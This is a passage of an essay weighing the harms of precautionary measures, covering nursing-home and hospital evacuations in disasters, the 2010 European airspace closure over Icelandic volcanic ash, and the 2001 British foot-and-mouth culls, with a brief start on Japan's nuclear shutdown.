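Hospital patients closer to the plant fared worse. At Futaba Hospital, a few kilometres from the reactors, the patients who could walk left on 12 March, while many bedridden patients stayed behind with very few staff. Buses came for some of them two days later and took many hours to reach a school that lacked the equipment to treat them. Many of the patients who died in the hospital evacuations came from Futaba. These patients were harmed both by staying and by leaving, because the authorities had evacuated the surrounding area before arranging a way to move them.

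Patients were still in danger after they reached a working hospital. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals* follows people who arrived at Aizu Chuo Hospital, farther inland, between 15 and 26 March. About 48% of them died within nine months, compared with 23% of the nursing-home residents whom Nomura and colleagues followed. Much of that gap must come from how ill the patients already were, and nobody knows how many would have died if they had stayed where they were with their usual nurses.

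### When staying is deadlier

St. Rita's, a nursing home in St. Bernard Parish, Louisiana, did not evacuate before Katrina, and 35 residents drowned when floodwater filled the building, according to AMU Edge, a university blog. Dosa and colleagues included these deaths in their analysis and still found evacuation more dangerous than staying overall. Most homes in the region did not flood, however, so the averages from the hurricane studies would have been a poor guide for St. Rita's or any other home that was going to flood.

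Irma left the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, near Miami, otherwise undamaged but knocked out power to its air conditioning. The temperature inside climbed, and 12 residents died. A medical examiner ruled that heat was the main cause in many of the deaths. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that, among 54,095 Florida nursing-home residents, those whose homes lost power had higher odds of dying within seven and 30 days of the storm. Staying without power is a different choice from staying with it, but the earlier comparisons of leaving with staying did not separate the two.

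Loss of power can also force a facility that sheltered in place to evacuate. After Hurricane Irma had passed, 40 nursing homes and 177 assisted-living communities in Florida evacuated, most of them because their generators were not working properly. Their residents went through both the hurricane and an evacuation.

Other disasters happened because an evacuation was poorly carried out. Twenty-three residents died in 2005 when a bus taking them away from Hurricane Rita caught fire near Wilmer, Texas. In 2021 the owner of several Louisiana nursing homes moved their residents into a warehouse before Hurricane Ida. Conditions there became so bad that the state had to move the residents again, and several died. Evacuating was defensible in both cases, and the harm came from the choice of bus or warehouse.

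### What a home needs in order to stay

A nursing home first has to be above flood water, since a generator doesn't help in a flooded building. Hyer and Dosa want new homes built away from flood zones and strong enough to withstand a storm, with generators raised above the water. The building also has to be sound. One Florida administrator whose nursing home was outside the evacuation zone evacuated before Irma anyway because the new building's roof leaked.

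A home then needs enough power to run air conditioning and medical equipment as well as the lights. Florida responded to Hollywood Hills with emergency rules requiring nursing homes and assisted-living facilities to have a generator and enough fuel to keep the temperature at or below 80°F (27°C) for 96 hours after a power cut. Storing fuel on site is safer than relying on a delivery contract. After Katrina, officials in Mississippi seized a truck of diesel bound for a large nursing home's generators.

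Staff have to stay too, often for days and while their own houses are at risk. Some Florida homes ask employees to commit at the start of hurricane season, divide them into teams and let them bring their families. The Minamisoma residents also depended on staff staying, and a home has to arrange this in advance.

Outside help for nursing homes has improved since Hurricane Katrina. Before then, most states did not count nursing homes as health-care facilities in emergencies, and a home could wait up to two weeks for its power to be restored, with the same priority as day spas. By 2007, five Gulf Coast states had extensively included nursing homes in their emergency planning. But federal grants for strengthening buildings excluded for-profit owners, who ran about 70% of American nursing homes at the time.

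Written requirements have a weaker record. McKnight's reported that when federal inspectors reviewed the emergency plans of 24 homes in 2012, every plan lacked about half the tasks on a 70-item checklist. A later study of 920 homes exposed to Hurricane Ian in 2022, *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes*, reports a 12% higher risk of hospital admission where inspections had lapsed, but no difference in deaths. Homes cited for breaking a safety standard did no worse than the rest. Perhaps the standards miss what matters in a storm, or an overdue inspection may be a sign of other trouble in the area. Florida's rule is easier to defend because it requires equipment that deals with a known cause of death, yet few states with similar hurricane risk have copied it. Homes would have to pay for the equipment, and until the Irma research there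 was little evidence of benefit to weigh against the cost.

Even a well-equipped nursing home needs a way to evacuate in case the building fails, and it has to compete with everyone else for transport. Texas had booked so many buses for people living in their own homes that nursing homes there struggled to hire any. In 2007, Duval County, Florida, which includes Jacksonville, had 107 ambulances and 9,500 licensed beds in its hospitals, nursing homes and assisted-living facilities.

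## Setting the danger threshold at zero in the 2010 closure of European airspace

The harm from closing airspace is mainly lost money and time, whereas moving frail people can kill them. In April 2010, European authorities closed more airspace than anyone had before, because an Icelandic volcano was throwing out ash and the rules did not allow aircraft to fly through any amount of it.

### What ash does to a jet engine

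Volcanic ash consists of splinters of glass and crystal. They are harder than an aircraft's windows, paint and aluminium, and at flying speed they sandblast all three. Inside the engine they wear down the compressor, the rows of spinning blades that squeeze the incoming air.

The ash also melts. Gas in the hottest part of a jet engine reaches 1,250 to 1,600°C, according to Rolls-Royce engineer Rory Clarkson's *Ash deposition and what damage this can cause the engine* (2016). *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles* (Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues, 2011) reports that the glass in this volcano's ash is fully molten at 1,147°C. Molten ash sticks to the turbine, behind the combustion chamber, and narrows the passage where the gas leaves. If the blockage grows, the airflow through the compressor can break down, which engineers call a surge, and the engine loses thrust.

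In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through ash from Mount Galunggung in Indonesia and all four engines failed. The pilot restarted three of them after they had cooled during the descent, and landed with 263 people on board. In 1989 a KLM 747 lost engine power in ash from Mount Redoubt in Alaska. Engineers estimated from the damage that the ash in the worst encounters possibly reached 2,000 milligrams per cubic metre of air, according to Schumann, Weinzierl and colleagues (2011), in *Airborne observations of the Eyjafjalla volcano ash cloud over Europe*.

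The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, set up regional Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres to warn of ash clouds. Its guidance to pilots, in Clarkson's summary, was "AVOID, AVOID, AVOID". The rules required authorities to close airspace whenever they expected any ash in it, and specified no safe concentration for flight.

### From a forecast to closed airspace

On 14 April 2010, meltwater from the glacier on top of Eyjafjallajökull reached the magma, causing explosions that shattered it into unusually fine ash and sent the ash more than 9 km up. Strong westerly winds carried the ash to central Europe within a day or two, and it stayed there for several days.

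The Met Office, Britain's weather service, runs the London advisory centre, which covers Iceland. The centre's model tracks ash particles along the forecast winds. It requires the height of the plume, the amount of ash emitted and the size of the particles, and during an eruption forecasters have to estimate much of this from few observations. London issued advisories showing the areas at risk, and national authorities closed airspace based on these. CAPA's *EUROCONTROL* (2010) gives the daily figures from Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic.

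| Date | Flights in European airspace | Change from the same day a week before |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | 28,087 | +0.6% |
| 15 April | 20,842 | −27% |
| 16 April | 11,659 | −59% |
| 17 April | 4,886 | −78% |
| 18 April (expected) | 4,000 | −84% |

By 20 April airlines had cancelled more than 100,000 flights and 23 countries had stopped air traffic. The closures affected about 10 million passenger journeys. Shorter closures in various places until 18 May led airlines to cancel about 7,000 more flights.

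### Why a limit of zero closes almost everything

Ash thins out as it spreads, but it takes a long time to disappear. In the clouds that Schumann and colleagues sampled, the concentration halved in a little less than a day. Suppose the volcano puts a mass M of ash into a layer of air of depth d, and the authorities close all airspace where the concentration is at least c. The largest area they could have to close is

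A = M / (c × d)

With a limit of 4 mg per cubic metre, a million tonnes of ash in a layer 1 km deep could close at most 250,000 square kilometres of airspace, roughly the size of the United Kingdom. That is about a tenth of the ash that Schumann and colleagues estimate the whole eruption sent far from the volcano. At 2 mg the closed area could be as large as Spain, and at 0.2 mg it could cover about half of Europe. Real ash clouds are uneven and lose particles on the way, so the actual areas would be smaller. But as the limit approaches zero, the maximum area grows without bound, and the closure extends wherever the wind takes the ash. A computer model will keep calculating ever smaller concentrations for as long as it runs.

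Under the action threshold, closing airspace at the faintest trace of ash is right if the closure does almost no harm, or if a trace is enough to bring down an aircraft. For years closures did little harm because airlines could usually fly around the ash. The 2008 eruption of Kasatochi, a volcano in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, delayed or cancelled 44 flights. Before 2010, the rule had never been applied to a cloud over an airspace as large and busy as Europe's, where airlines could not fly around the ash.

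In 2000 a NASA research aircraft flew by chance through a day-old ash cloud from Hekla, another Icelandic volcano, and engineers later found engine damage. Some took this as evidence that even thin ash can do serious harm, although Schumann and colleagues note that the damage may have had another cause. But aircraft fly in parts of Saudi Arabia and southern Morocco, where the air carries a yearly average of about 0.2 mg of desert dust per cubic metre. Dust is an imperfect guide to the risk from ash, because ash melts at a lower temperature.

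A zero limit also removes the need to measure how much ash a cloud contains or to learn how much an engine can take, since 0.1 mg and 100 mg are both over the limit. Clarkson says that engineers had a poor quantitative understanding of engine tolerance until 2010. Officials have their own reasons to prefer a zero threshold, mostly to do with blame, but without that knowledge even a bold regulator would have had no number to use.

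### The costs and who estimated them

The airlines' association, IATA, put lost airline revenue at more than $1.7 billion, according to AVweb's *Icelandic Volcano's Ash Cloud Impact, By The Numbers*. IATA had reason to favour a large figure, because it was criticising the closure and weaker airlines risked collapse without government aid. *The Economic Impact of Air Travel Restrictions* (2010), which Oxford Economics wrote for the aircraft maker Airbus, estimated that the first week cost the world $4.7 billion in GDP. The German Aerospace Center, DLR, put the loss at about €4 billion, and Gislason and colleagues cite a Reuters range of €1.5 to 2.5 billion.

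These figures measure different things, so they cannot be added together. Lost revenue overstates the airlines' loss, because a grounded aircraft burns no fuel and some passengers rebook. None of the figures includes the value of stranded travelers' time.

Even the larger estimates do not show that the closure was a mistake. A loss of $4.7 billion over 100,000 cancelled flights is $47,000 per flight, and the average flight would have carried about 100 people. If preventing one death is worth, for illustration, $10 million, a crash that kills everyone aboard costs $1 billion. The closure was then worthwhile if it prevented about five crashes, or one in every 21,000 flights. That is far above the normal accident rate, but airliners flying into a dense cloud near the volcano would almost certainly crash more often than that. Over southern Europe the risk must have been much lower. Cancelling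 a flight costs about as much in either place, so it makes sense to close airspace only where the ash is concentrated enough to raise the risk of a crash above one in 21,000 flights. In mid-April nobody knew what that concentration was.

### Agreeing a limit

While the airspace was closed, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority began discussing a safe ash concentration, hoping to restart flights. According to Schumann and colleagues, aviation experts agreed provisional limits on 20 April. Aircraft could fly without special attention below 0.2 mg per cubic metre and should stay out above 2 mg. From 21 May, an ICAO contingency plan for Europe and the North Atlantic classed ash concentrations as low up to 2 mg, medium from 2 to 4 mg and high from 4 mg upwards.

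The engine evidence came largely from the manufacturers. Rolls-Royce drew up a "Safe-to-Fly" chart that plotted known cases of engines meeting ash against the concentration in each case. *A re-evaluation of the 2010 quantitative understanding* (Clarkson, Majewicz and Mack, 2016) describes how the chart guided the use of the Met Office's forecasts. In *Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions*, Clarkson and Simpson count about 239 known encounters between aircraft and ash since 1975, but very few have enough information to estimate both the concentration and how long the aircraft was in the cloud. A later version of the chart still had only 11 cases in 2014. Clarkson's own slides label the 2 mg line "a number agreed in 2010", which seems fair.

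Before April 2010 there was no official limit on the ash concentration in which aircraft could fly. Some of the evidence needed to set one existed, including engine tests, analyses of the 1980s incidents and military experience of flying in sand and dust. But a limit is useful only with a forecast in the same units, and the volcanic ash advisory centres in London and Toulouse have issued concentration forecasts only since 2010, according to Shorey (2025), in *Quantitative Volcanic Ash*. So both the limit and the forecasts needed to apply it were introduced during the emergency.

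Later work by Clarkson and Simpson suggests that engine damage depends on dose rather than on concentration alone. Dose is the ash concentration multiplied by the time an engine spends in the ash. They put the lowest dose that could threaten safety at 6 gram-seconds per cubic metre, which an engine would reach after about 50 minutes at 2 mg per cubic metre or 25 minutes at 4 mg. An engine that stays below this dose may still need expensive repairs.

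That boundary is deliberately cautious. It includes all eight cases with a confirmed or possible threat to safety, but also nine in which safety was not affected. In 2015 NASA and the US Air Force ran an engine for nearly seven hours in air containing 10 mg of ash per cubic metre, about 40 times the boundary dose. The engine got hotter and its compressor wore, but it kept running. However, the test took place on the ground, and in many modern engines ash build-up is most critical during climb and cruise. A limit in milligrams also doesn't account for differences between types of ash. Song, Lavallée and colleagues (2016) point out in *Volcanic ash melting under conditions relevant to ash turbine interactions* that the temperature at which ash melts depends on its chemistry, which varies widely.

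### Was the ash over Europe dangerous?

Gislason and colleagues collected dry ash about 55 km east of the crater on 15 April, a day after the explosive phase began, and again on 27 April, after water had stopped flowing into the crater. The early ash was much finer, and at least a fifth of its mass was in particles under 10 micrometres across, small enough to travel far. The particles were still sharp after two weeks of stirring in water, and they would have melted easily in an engine. The researchers concluded that concerns for air transport were "well grounded".

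A press account, *Ash analysis validates volcano no-fly* (2011), went further than the research supports when it said that the authorities "certainly made the right decision". Samples from the ground in Iceland show that the ash was of a dangerous kind, but not how much of it was in the air over Frankfurt or Paris. Gislason and colleagues reason that the ash had thinned so much by the time it reached Europe that only long exposure would be a real risk to people's lungs. The same thinning reduced the danger to engines, though an engine takes in far more air than a person does.

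Schumann and colleagues measured the ash with a DLR research jet, the Falcon, which made 17 flights between 19 April and 18 May and passed through ash 34 times. The measured concentration never reached 1 mg per cubic metre, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two. The jet spent a few minutes in up to 0.8 mg and about an hour in roughly 0.2 mg, and its engines were undamaged. The hour at 0.2 mg was only about an eighth of the dose that Clarkson and Simpson treat as the safety boundary, so it is weak evidence about the safety of long flights at 2 mg.

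The Falcon did not fly until 19 April, so it missed the densest ash. Ground instruments in Leipzig and Munich measured the ash on the earlier days, and their highest reading, on 16 and 17 April, was 1.35 mg per cubic metre. At that concentration an engine would need about 74 minutes to reach the boundary dose. The layers were typically 100 to 300 km wide, so an airliner would cross one in 20 minutes or less. Much of German airspace could probably have stayed open under the limits agreed on 20 April, though if the readings were too low by a factor of two, the peak was above 2 mg. This conclusion does not extend to airspace closer to Iceland, where the ash was fresher.

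On this evidence, ordering the first closures was reasonable. Authorities had a forecast of ash, knew of two near-disasters, and had no set limit for how much ash was tolerable. If they had wrongly kept the airspace open, thousands of flights a day would have been exposed at once. Regulators had made their mistake years earlier, when they wrote a rule for closing airspace without working out how to measure ash or how much of it an engine could withstand.

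That omission meant several days without evidence while the Falcon was being fitted with instruments. Its first measurements over Germany contributed to the decision to reopen. IATA argued that earlier testing could have opened some airspace sooner, which was in its interest, but the evidence also supports it. Not all the measurements supported flying, however. The Falcon's flights over the North Atlantic on 1 and 2 May led London to raise its estimate of how much ash the volcano was producing.

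### The rules since 2010

Schumann and colleagues offer a small test of the new limits. On 17 and 18 May 2010, a good part of central European airspace held more than 0.2 mg of ash per cubic metre but far less than 2 mg, much as London had forecast. They conclude that Germany did not need to close its airspace, which the old rule would have required. When Grímsvötn, another Icelandic volcano, erupted more powerfully in May 2011, airlines cancelled far fewer flights than the year before. The new limits probably helped, but it is unclear how much, because the eruption was also shorter and the winds were different.

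The limit then moved back towards zero. Since 2015 the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has required makers of new engines to establish how much ash they can withstand. But according to Clarkson in 2016, EASA's operating principle was still to avoid ash that is visible or that instruments can detect, and satellites begin to detect ash at about 0.2 mg. He asked whether anyone still had a reason to study what engines can withstand above that level. A limit tied to detection is also flawed because it becomes stricter whenever the instruments improve, even if the engines stay the same.

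The forecasts that London and Toulouse introduced on 27 November 2025 are meant to move airlines away from a zero threshold. Shorey says the earlier charts had three layers of altitude and three bands of concentration. The Met Office's *Clearing the air* (2025) says the new service forecasts ash concentration in 12 layers, from the ground to about 60,000 feet, at three-hour intervals for a day ahead. The service also gives the probability that the ash will exceed each of four levels, which VAAC London lists as 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 mg per cubic metre. An airline can therefore weigh that probability against the cost of cancelling, whereas in April 2010 it had only the forecast edge of the cloud. It may fly through low concentrations if the engine manufacturer has certified the engine for them and the national aviation authority agrees.

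The seven other advisory centres should provide the new forecasts from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO (2026). Until then, conventional charts continue alongside the new forecasts (AIN, *ICAO introduces new and improved volcanic ash forecast*, 2026).

The Met Office estimates that a repeat of the 2010 eruption would now cause half as much disruption as it did that April. The Met Office built the service itself, and no eruption on that scale has yet tested it. If the estimate is right and disruption is measured in cancelled flights, airlines would still cancel about 50,000 flights.

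## Destroying healthy herds on a forecast in the 2001 British foot-and-mouth epidemic

In the spring of 2001, British officials killed the livestock on more than 8,000 farms where nobody had confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, partly because scientists had calculated that these farms would otherwise help it spread. Unlike an airspace closure, the slaughter could not be reversed if the forecast turned out too gloomy.

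Foot-and-mouth is a viral disease of cattle, sheep, pigs and goats that causes fever and blisters in the mouth and on the feet. It kills few animals except the young, but survivors may stay lame, breed badly or give less milk, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). An animal can shed the virus for days before it looks ill, and infected sheep often never look ill. Countries free of the disease can export meat and livestock more easily, so they kill every infected herd to stay free of it, a policy vets call stamping out.

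Under stamping out, infected herds die because they are slaughtered, and hardly ever because of the virus. Killing healthy herds as well therefore saves livestock only if it spares more herds from later slaughter than it destroys.

### How the virus got ahead of the vets

*Foot and Mouth Disease 2001*, the report of the official inquiry (Anderson, 2002), traces the epidemic to a pig farm in Northumberland, where the animals had probably eaten swill containing illegally imported meat. The farmer did not report the disease, and the wind probably carried the virus to nearby sheep. Sixteen of those sheep went to market on 13 February. A dealer took some of them on to Longtown market, near Carlisle, where they may have exposed another 24,500 sheep.

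A vet noticed sick pigs at an abattoir in Essex on 19 February, and a laboratory confirmed foot-and-mouth the next day. By then at least 57 farms had the virus. Another 62 probably caught it before the Ministry of Agriculture banned all livestock movements on 23 February. The ministry had planned for no more than ten infected farms at a time.

Vets could not keep up with the epidemic. By 11 March they had confirmed 164 cases, and more than 40,000 carcasses lay rotting in Cumbria. That morning the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, said on television that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. Anderson's inquiry found that it was out of control by any reasonable measure. Kahn (2009), in *Modeling disease spread*, says the government turned to an ad hoc group of mathematical modellers because the slaughter of infected herds was slow and the ministry was still recovering from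 mad cow disease.

### The case for killing the neighbours

If each infected farm passes the virus to 1.5 others on average before vets kill its animals, 100 cases lead to 150, which lead to 225. If vets can kill the animals on a third of newly infected farms before those farms pass the virus on, each case leads to only one more on average, and the epidemic stops growing.

From the second week the virus mostly spread less than 3 km at a time, so neighbouring farms were the obvious place to look for it. On 23 March the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, announced that vets were to kill all susceptible animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of confirming the disease, and all those on adjoining farms within 48 hours. The killing on adjoining farms became known as the contiguous cull.

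Three teams supplied models. At Imperial College London, Neil Ferguson, Christl Donnelly and Roy Anderson (not the Iain Anderson who chaired the inquiry) wrote equations for the average course of the epidemic. Matt Keeling and his colleagues simulated individual farms on a map. Roger Morris, a vet from New Zealand, and his colleagues adapted a simulation program that existed before the outbreak.

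Donaldson (2016) writes in *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* that Imperial's model did the most to shape the rule. Donaldson ran the Pirbright laboratory, which diagnosed the disease, and opposed the contiguous cull as a member of King's advisory group. He objects that the modellers ignored which species each farm kept, though pigs, cattle and sheep differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how much it takes to infect them. The modellers also assumed that a whole herd became infected at once and shed virus at the maximum rate until it was killed. These assumptions make a farm, especially a sheep farm, look more dangerous to its neighbours than it is, and so overstate the benefit of killing neighbouring herds quickly.

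Keeling's team did distinguish between species. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, used a later version of that model, in which an infected farm passes the virus to a healthy one at the rate

infectiousness of the infected farm × susceptibility of the healthy farm × K(distance)

A farm's infectiousness and susceptibility both rise with the number of cattle and sheep on it. K falls as the distance between farms grows, and the modellers estimated it from cases in which investigators had traced how the virus travelled. Because infection is a matter of chance, each run of the model gives a different epidemic, and many runs give a range of outcomes.

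In a model like this, killing livestock on neighbouring farms slows the virus in two ways. It destroys infected herds that do not yet look ill, and it removes healthy herds that the virus would otherwise reach. Officials defended the culls as a way of finding hidden infection. Most of the herds killed were healthy, but Tildesley and colleagues point out that killing healthy herds was never an explicit aim.

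The government's advisers warned in mid-March that cases could grow exponentially as long as vets were only reacting to outbreaks. On 21 March Roy Anderson told the BBC that the infection was "not going to peak for many weeks to come".

### The toll, and why counts of it differ

The National Audit Office counted 2,026 infected premises. Officials also killed the animals on 250 farms where they suspected the disease, and on 8,570 farms as a precaution. Only 18.6% of the farms whose livestock were killed to control the disease were confirmed cases. Almost a tenth of the country's farms lost animals, according to *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*.

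About 5,300 of the precautionary culls were on farms that officials considered at particular risk. These farms either neighboured an infected farm or were "dangerous contacts", which had some other link to a case, such as a vehicle that had visited both farms. Officials recorded the two kinds inconsistently, so the number of farms in the contiguous cull cannot be known exactly. Most of the other 3,260 or so precautionary culls were part of a separate cull of sheep within 3 km of infected farms in Cumbria and south-west Scotland.

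Counts of animals vary far more:

- About 4.2 million is the number killed for disease control.
- About 6.5 million adds 2.3 million killed for welfare reasons, because the movement ban had trapped them without grazing or left lambs with no market. *Foot and Mouth Disease and Cryptosporidiosis* uses a lower welfare figure and arrives at 6.2 million.
- About ten million is the estimate in Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*. Much of the gap may be newborn lambs and calves. The ministry left many of these out of its database because it valued them together with their mothers, and it could not say how many there were.

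The argument over the cull rarely covers the 2.3 million animals slaughtered for welfare reasons, but the response to the epidemic caused those deaths too. The movement ban, which both sides accept was necessary, led to more than half as many deaths as the slaughter for disease control. Some of those deaths were avoidable even under the ban, because the government paid farmers so well for welfare slaughter that many turned to it before trying anything else.

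The previous large epidemic, in 1967–68, infected slightly more premises (2,364) than the 2001 epidemic, but only 442,000 animals were slaughtered. That is 187 for each infected farm, compared with about 2,070 in 2001. However, the 1967–68 epidemic mainly hit dairy farms, and dairy herds are smaller than sheep flocks.

### Did the cull end the epidemic?

The contiguous cull officially began on 27 March, though Donaldson dates its implementation to the 29th. Later analysis, which Donaldson cites, puts the peak of new infections earlier, at 16 March in Dumfries and Galloway and at 21 March or before for the whole country. Confirmed cases did not peak until 30 March, because cases were confirmed days after infection, so the cull appeared to cause the decline that followed. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Destructive tension* that the movement ban and the slaughter of infected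 herds had already controlled the spread a week before the contiguous cull began.

This is good evidence that the cull did not turn the epidemic around, but weaker evidence that it did nothing, because killing neighbouring herds could still have sped up the decline. Several other changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to credit the decline to any one of them. The army arrived in Devon and Cumbria between 19 and 21 March, more vets were at work, and from late March they killed infected herds more quickly.

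Infection was also rare on the farms where vets culled animals as a precaution. Mansley and colleagues report that blood tests on sheep from the 3 km cull found evidence of infection in only one flock. For precautionary culls as a whole, Tildesley and colleagues accept estimates as low as a few per cent of farms infected. At 3%, about 8,300 of the 8,570 farms would have been free of the virus.

The modellers reply that the cull worked anyway, mainly because it left fewer farms with livestock around each case. Tildesley and colleagues simulated the 2001 epidemic under different policies, keeping the other culls and the actual delays in slaughter. They counted every farm that lost its livestock, whether it was infected or culled as a precaution, so the totals include the harm done by the cull.

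| Policy for neighbouring farms | Average number of farms losing livestock | 95% range | Average duration in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 9,499–16,188 | 346 |
| Cull mainly the lowest-risk neighbours | 11,405 | 9,105–13,186 | 234 |
| Cull neighbours at random | 10,413 | 8,504–11,796 | 208 |
| Cull mainly the highest-risk neighbours | 9,287 | 7,965–10,743 | 191 |
| Cull all neighbours | 9,223 | 7,525–11,040 | 195 |
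| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | | 220 |

By these averages, the cull saved about 2,500 farms and four months. But the simulated epidemics end even without it, so the modellers can claim at most that the cull made the epidemic smaller and shorter. The real total of 10,598 farms is also well within the range for an epidemic with no contiguous cull.

The saving from culling neighbouring herds depends on how easily the virus spreads. When Tildesley and colleagues lowered the transmission rate far enough in their model, the cull only added to the losses, and above a critical rate the best policy was to kill all the neighbouring herds. Their estimate of the 2001 rate falls in the range where the cull helps. They derived that estimate from the 2001 data, and one of them, Keeling, belonged to the team that built the original model. Their model does meet Donaldson's objection about species, but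 it dates from 2009 and cannot justify a decision that ministers made in 2001 using a cruder model.

Critics and modellers agree that officials often culled animals on the wrong neighbouring farms. Cattle farms and large farms were the most likely to catch and spread the virus, but the precautionary culls fell mostly on small sheep farms. When the government relaxed the rule in late April, it exempted some cattle along with rare breeds. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that the poor choice of farms led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 extra farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month. In their simulations, sparing the 10 to 30% of neighbouring farms at lowest risk made almost no difference to the total number of farms lost, so culling neighbours regardless of what animals they kept had little benefit.

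Other countries culled far more widely for each infected farm. France had two infected farms and killed 58,000 animals, while the Republic of Ireland had one and killed 60,000. Both outbreaks were over within two weeks. But both countries knew from Britain's reports that the virus was coming, and had started looking for recently imported British livestock. Their success does not show that culling so widely would have worked in Britain, where the virus had spread unnoticed for weeks.

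### Acting on a model that nobody can check in time

On 11 March the minister said the disease was under control, and on 21 March a leading modeller said it was not. Later analysis suggests both were wrong at the time. Infections peaked about nine days before confirmed cases did, so the epidemic still appeared to be growing after it had begun to shrink.

Waiting to see whether cases would fall was also risky. If infections had still been doubling every nine days, waiting nine days would have doubled the epidemic. Tildesley and colleagues similarly argue that culling too little is far riskier than culling too much. In simulated outbreaks starting in Surrey, where livestock are sparse, the contiguous cull raised the average loss from 30 farms to 32. In those starting in Cumbria, it cut the average loss from 9,207 farms to 6,018. These results are a strong reason to cull in Cumbria if the model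 is right about how the virus spreads, but they can't be used to test the model because it produced them.

Matching the national curve doesn't prove much either. Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008) note in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* that claims for the models generally rest on fairly coarse comparisons with the data. A model could be wrong in many ways about which farm infected which and still produce the right total. On 12 March the ministry's scientists tentatively forecast 1,000 to 2,000 cases, which was very close to the final count, but one good forecast could be luck.

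The cull could have supplied a better check, because vets could have tested each slaughtered neighbour for the virus. Testing the first few hundred farms would have shown within a week or two whether a third of them were infected or only a few in a hundred. The Pirbright laboratory was overstretched, and its contract with the ministry required slow tests that could take two to four days, although faster ones existed. A low infection rate would not have refuted the argument for thinning out farms, but ministers would have known that this was now the main argument for the policy and that they had to defend it as the killing of healthy herds.

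It is hard to blame ministers for acting before they could be sure, given what they knew on 23 March. The choice of the broadest version of the rule is harder to defend, because the two foot-and-mouth experts from Pirbright objected to it for reasons that did not depend on later data. According to The Independent, Iain Anderson could not find out who had decided to extend the cull. The Royal Society's inquiry, which Donaldson quotes, concluded that governments should not rely on models that scientists develop during an outbreak. Building and testing models beforehand would at least give vets time to challenge the assumptions.

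### What the epidemic cost

The National Audit Office put the cost to the public sector at over £3 billion, including nearly £1.4 billion in payments to farmers. Farming and the food industry lost a further £0.6 billion after those payments. Tourism lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion in revenue, about eight times as much as farming and food. The Treasury estimated that the economy as a whole lost less than £2 billion. People who cancelled trips to places like the Lake District mostly spent the money on something else, though hotels there still lost the income.

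Tourism lost so much partly because local councils closed footpaths everywhere, even far from any infection, and had no simple way to reopen them. Television pictures of burning carcasses kept more visitors away. Tourism made up 6% of the economy in Cumbria and Devon and farming 4%, yet the agriculture ministry was in charge. Anderson called the widespread closures a mistake with hindsight. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the department should have kept the countryside open and never used mass pyres, according to Public Finance's *MPs slam Defras handling of foot and mouth*.

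Farmers received compensation for animals that officials killed. Those whose healthy animals were stuck behind movement restrictions got nothing unless they gave the animals up for slaughter, and some ended up worse off than neighbours who had lost their herds. Hotels and shops received very little.

Money does not cover the farmers' distress. Farmers in the badly infected areas were more likely to have scores on a standard mental-health questionnaire that suggested a possible psychiatric disorder, according to *Factors influencing psychological distress during a disease epidemic*. *Assessing the Social and Psychological Impacts of Endemic Animal Disease Amongst Farmers* links such distress to disease control breaking farmers' attachment to their animals, their land and the people around them. This harm comes mostly from the response, but as with the distress after Chernobyl, some of it belongs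 on the hazard's side of the comparison, because a cull that saved other farms spared their owners the same grief.

### Vaccination, and what governments did later

Vaccination was the main alternative to killing healthy animals. European Union law banned routine vaccination but allowed emergency vaccination as part of stamping out. In 2001 the case for it was clearest in Cumbria, where 200,000 cattle were still in their winter sheds and would soon go out to pasture that might carry the virus. Donaldson says that the government's scientific advisers, including the modellers, unanimously favoured vaccinating these cattle and letting them live.

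The government drew up plans to vaccinate but never carried them out. Farmers' unions and parts of the food industry opposed vaccination, which also threatened exports because countries that vaccinate have to wait longer before others accept them as free of the disease. By the time ministers agreed to vaccinate in Cumbria, the epidemic had passed its peak. The Netherlands vaccinated animals around its 26 infected farms, but later killed the vaccinated animals. It used the vaccine partly to slow the virus, because it could not slaughter and dispose of so many animals within four days.

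Tildesley and colleagues cite earlier modelling which found that well-targeted vaccination, combined with killing infected herds and dangerous contacts, would minimise the number of farms lost. They add that a contiguous cull alongside vaccination would tend to increase the losses, because it would often kill herds that the vaccine was already protecting. This result gives opponents of the cull only limited support, since it comes from the same family of models they reject.

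Britain's next outbreak came in August 2007, when the virus escaped from the Pirbright site. This time the government banned livestock movements across the country on the day the laboratory confirmed the disease. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) reports that vaccination teams were ready within five days, but ministers followed a decision plan agreed in advance and did not use them. Vets killed only infected herds and dangerous contacts. Officials declared the outbreak over on 8 September but confirmed another case four days later. In all, eight farms were infected.

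That success was partly luck. The virus escaped in Surrey, and Tildesley and colleagues found that killing neighbouring herds would not help in that kind of place. Officials also caught the outbreak early. The movement ban still caused hardship for sheep farmers in Scotland and Wales, who could not bring animals down from the hills to market.

When foot-and-mouth reached Germany in January 2025, and Hungary and Slovakia that spring, governments again relied on slaughtering infected herds and restricting movement. Hungary and Slovakia also vaccinated animals, but mainly to slow the virus until they could kill them.

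## Removing a service people depend on, as in Japan's nuclear shutdown

Shutting down a service as a precaution can hurt people far from the hazard, as the footpath closures of 2001 did. Its users either go without it or turn to a substitute, and the harm may not appear until months later.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped its nuclear reactors, and electricity became more expensive. Local committees could certify individual deaths caused by the evacuation, but nobody could certify that an elderly person had died of a heart attack because he turned down his heater to save money. Such deaths can be detected only by comparing many cities statistically, as *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) does.

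### From idle reactors to cold homes

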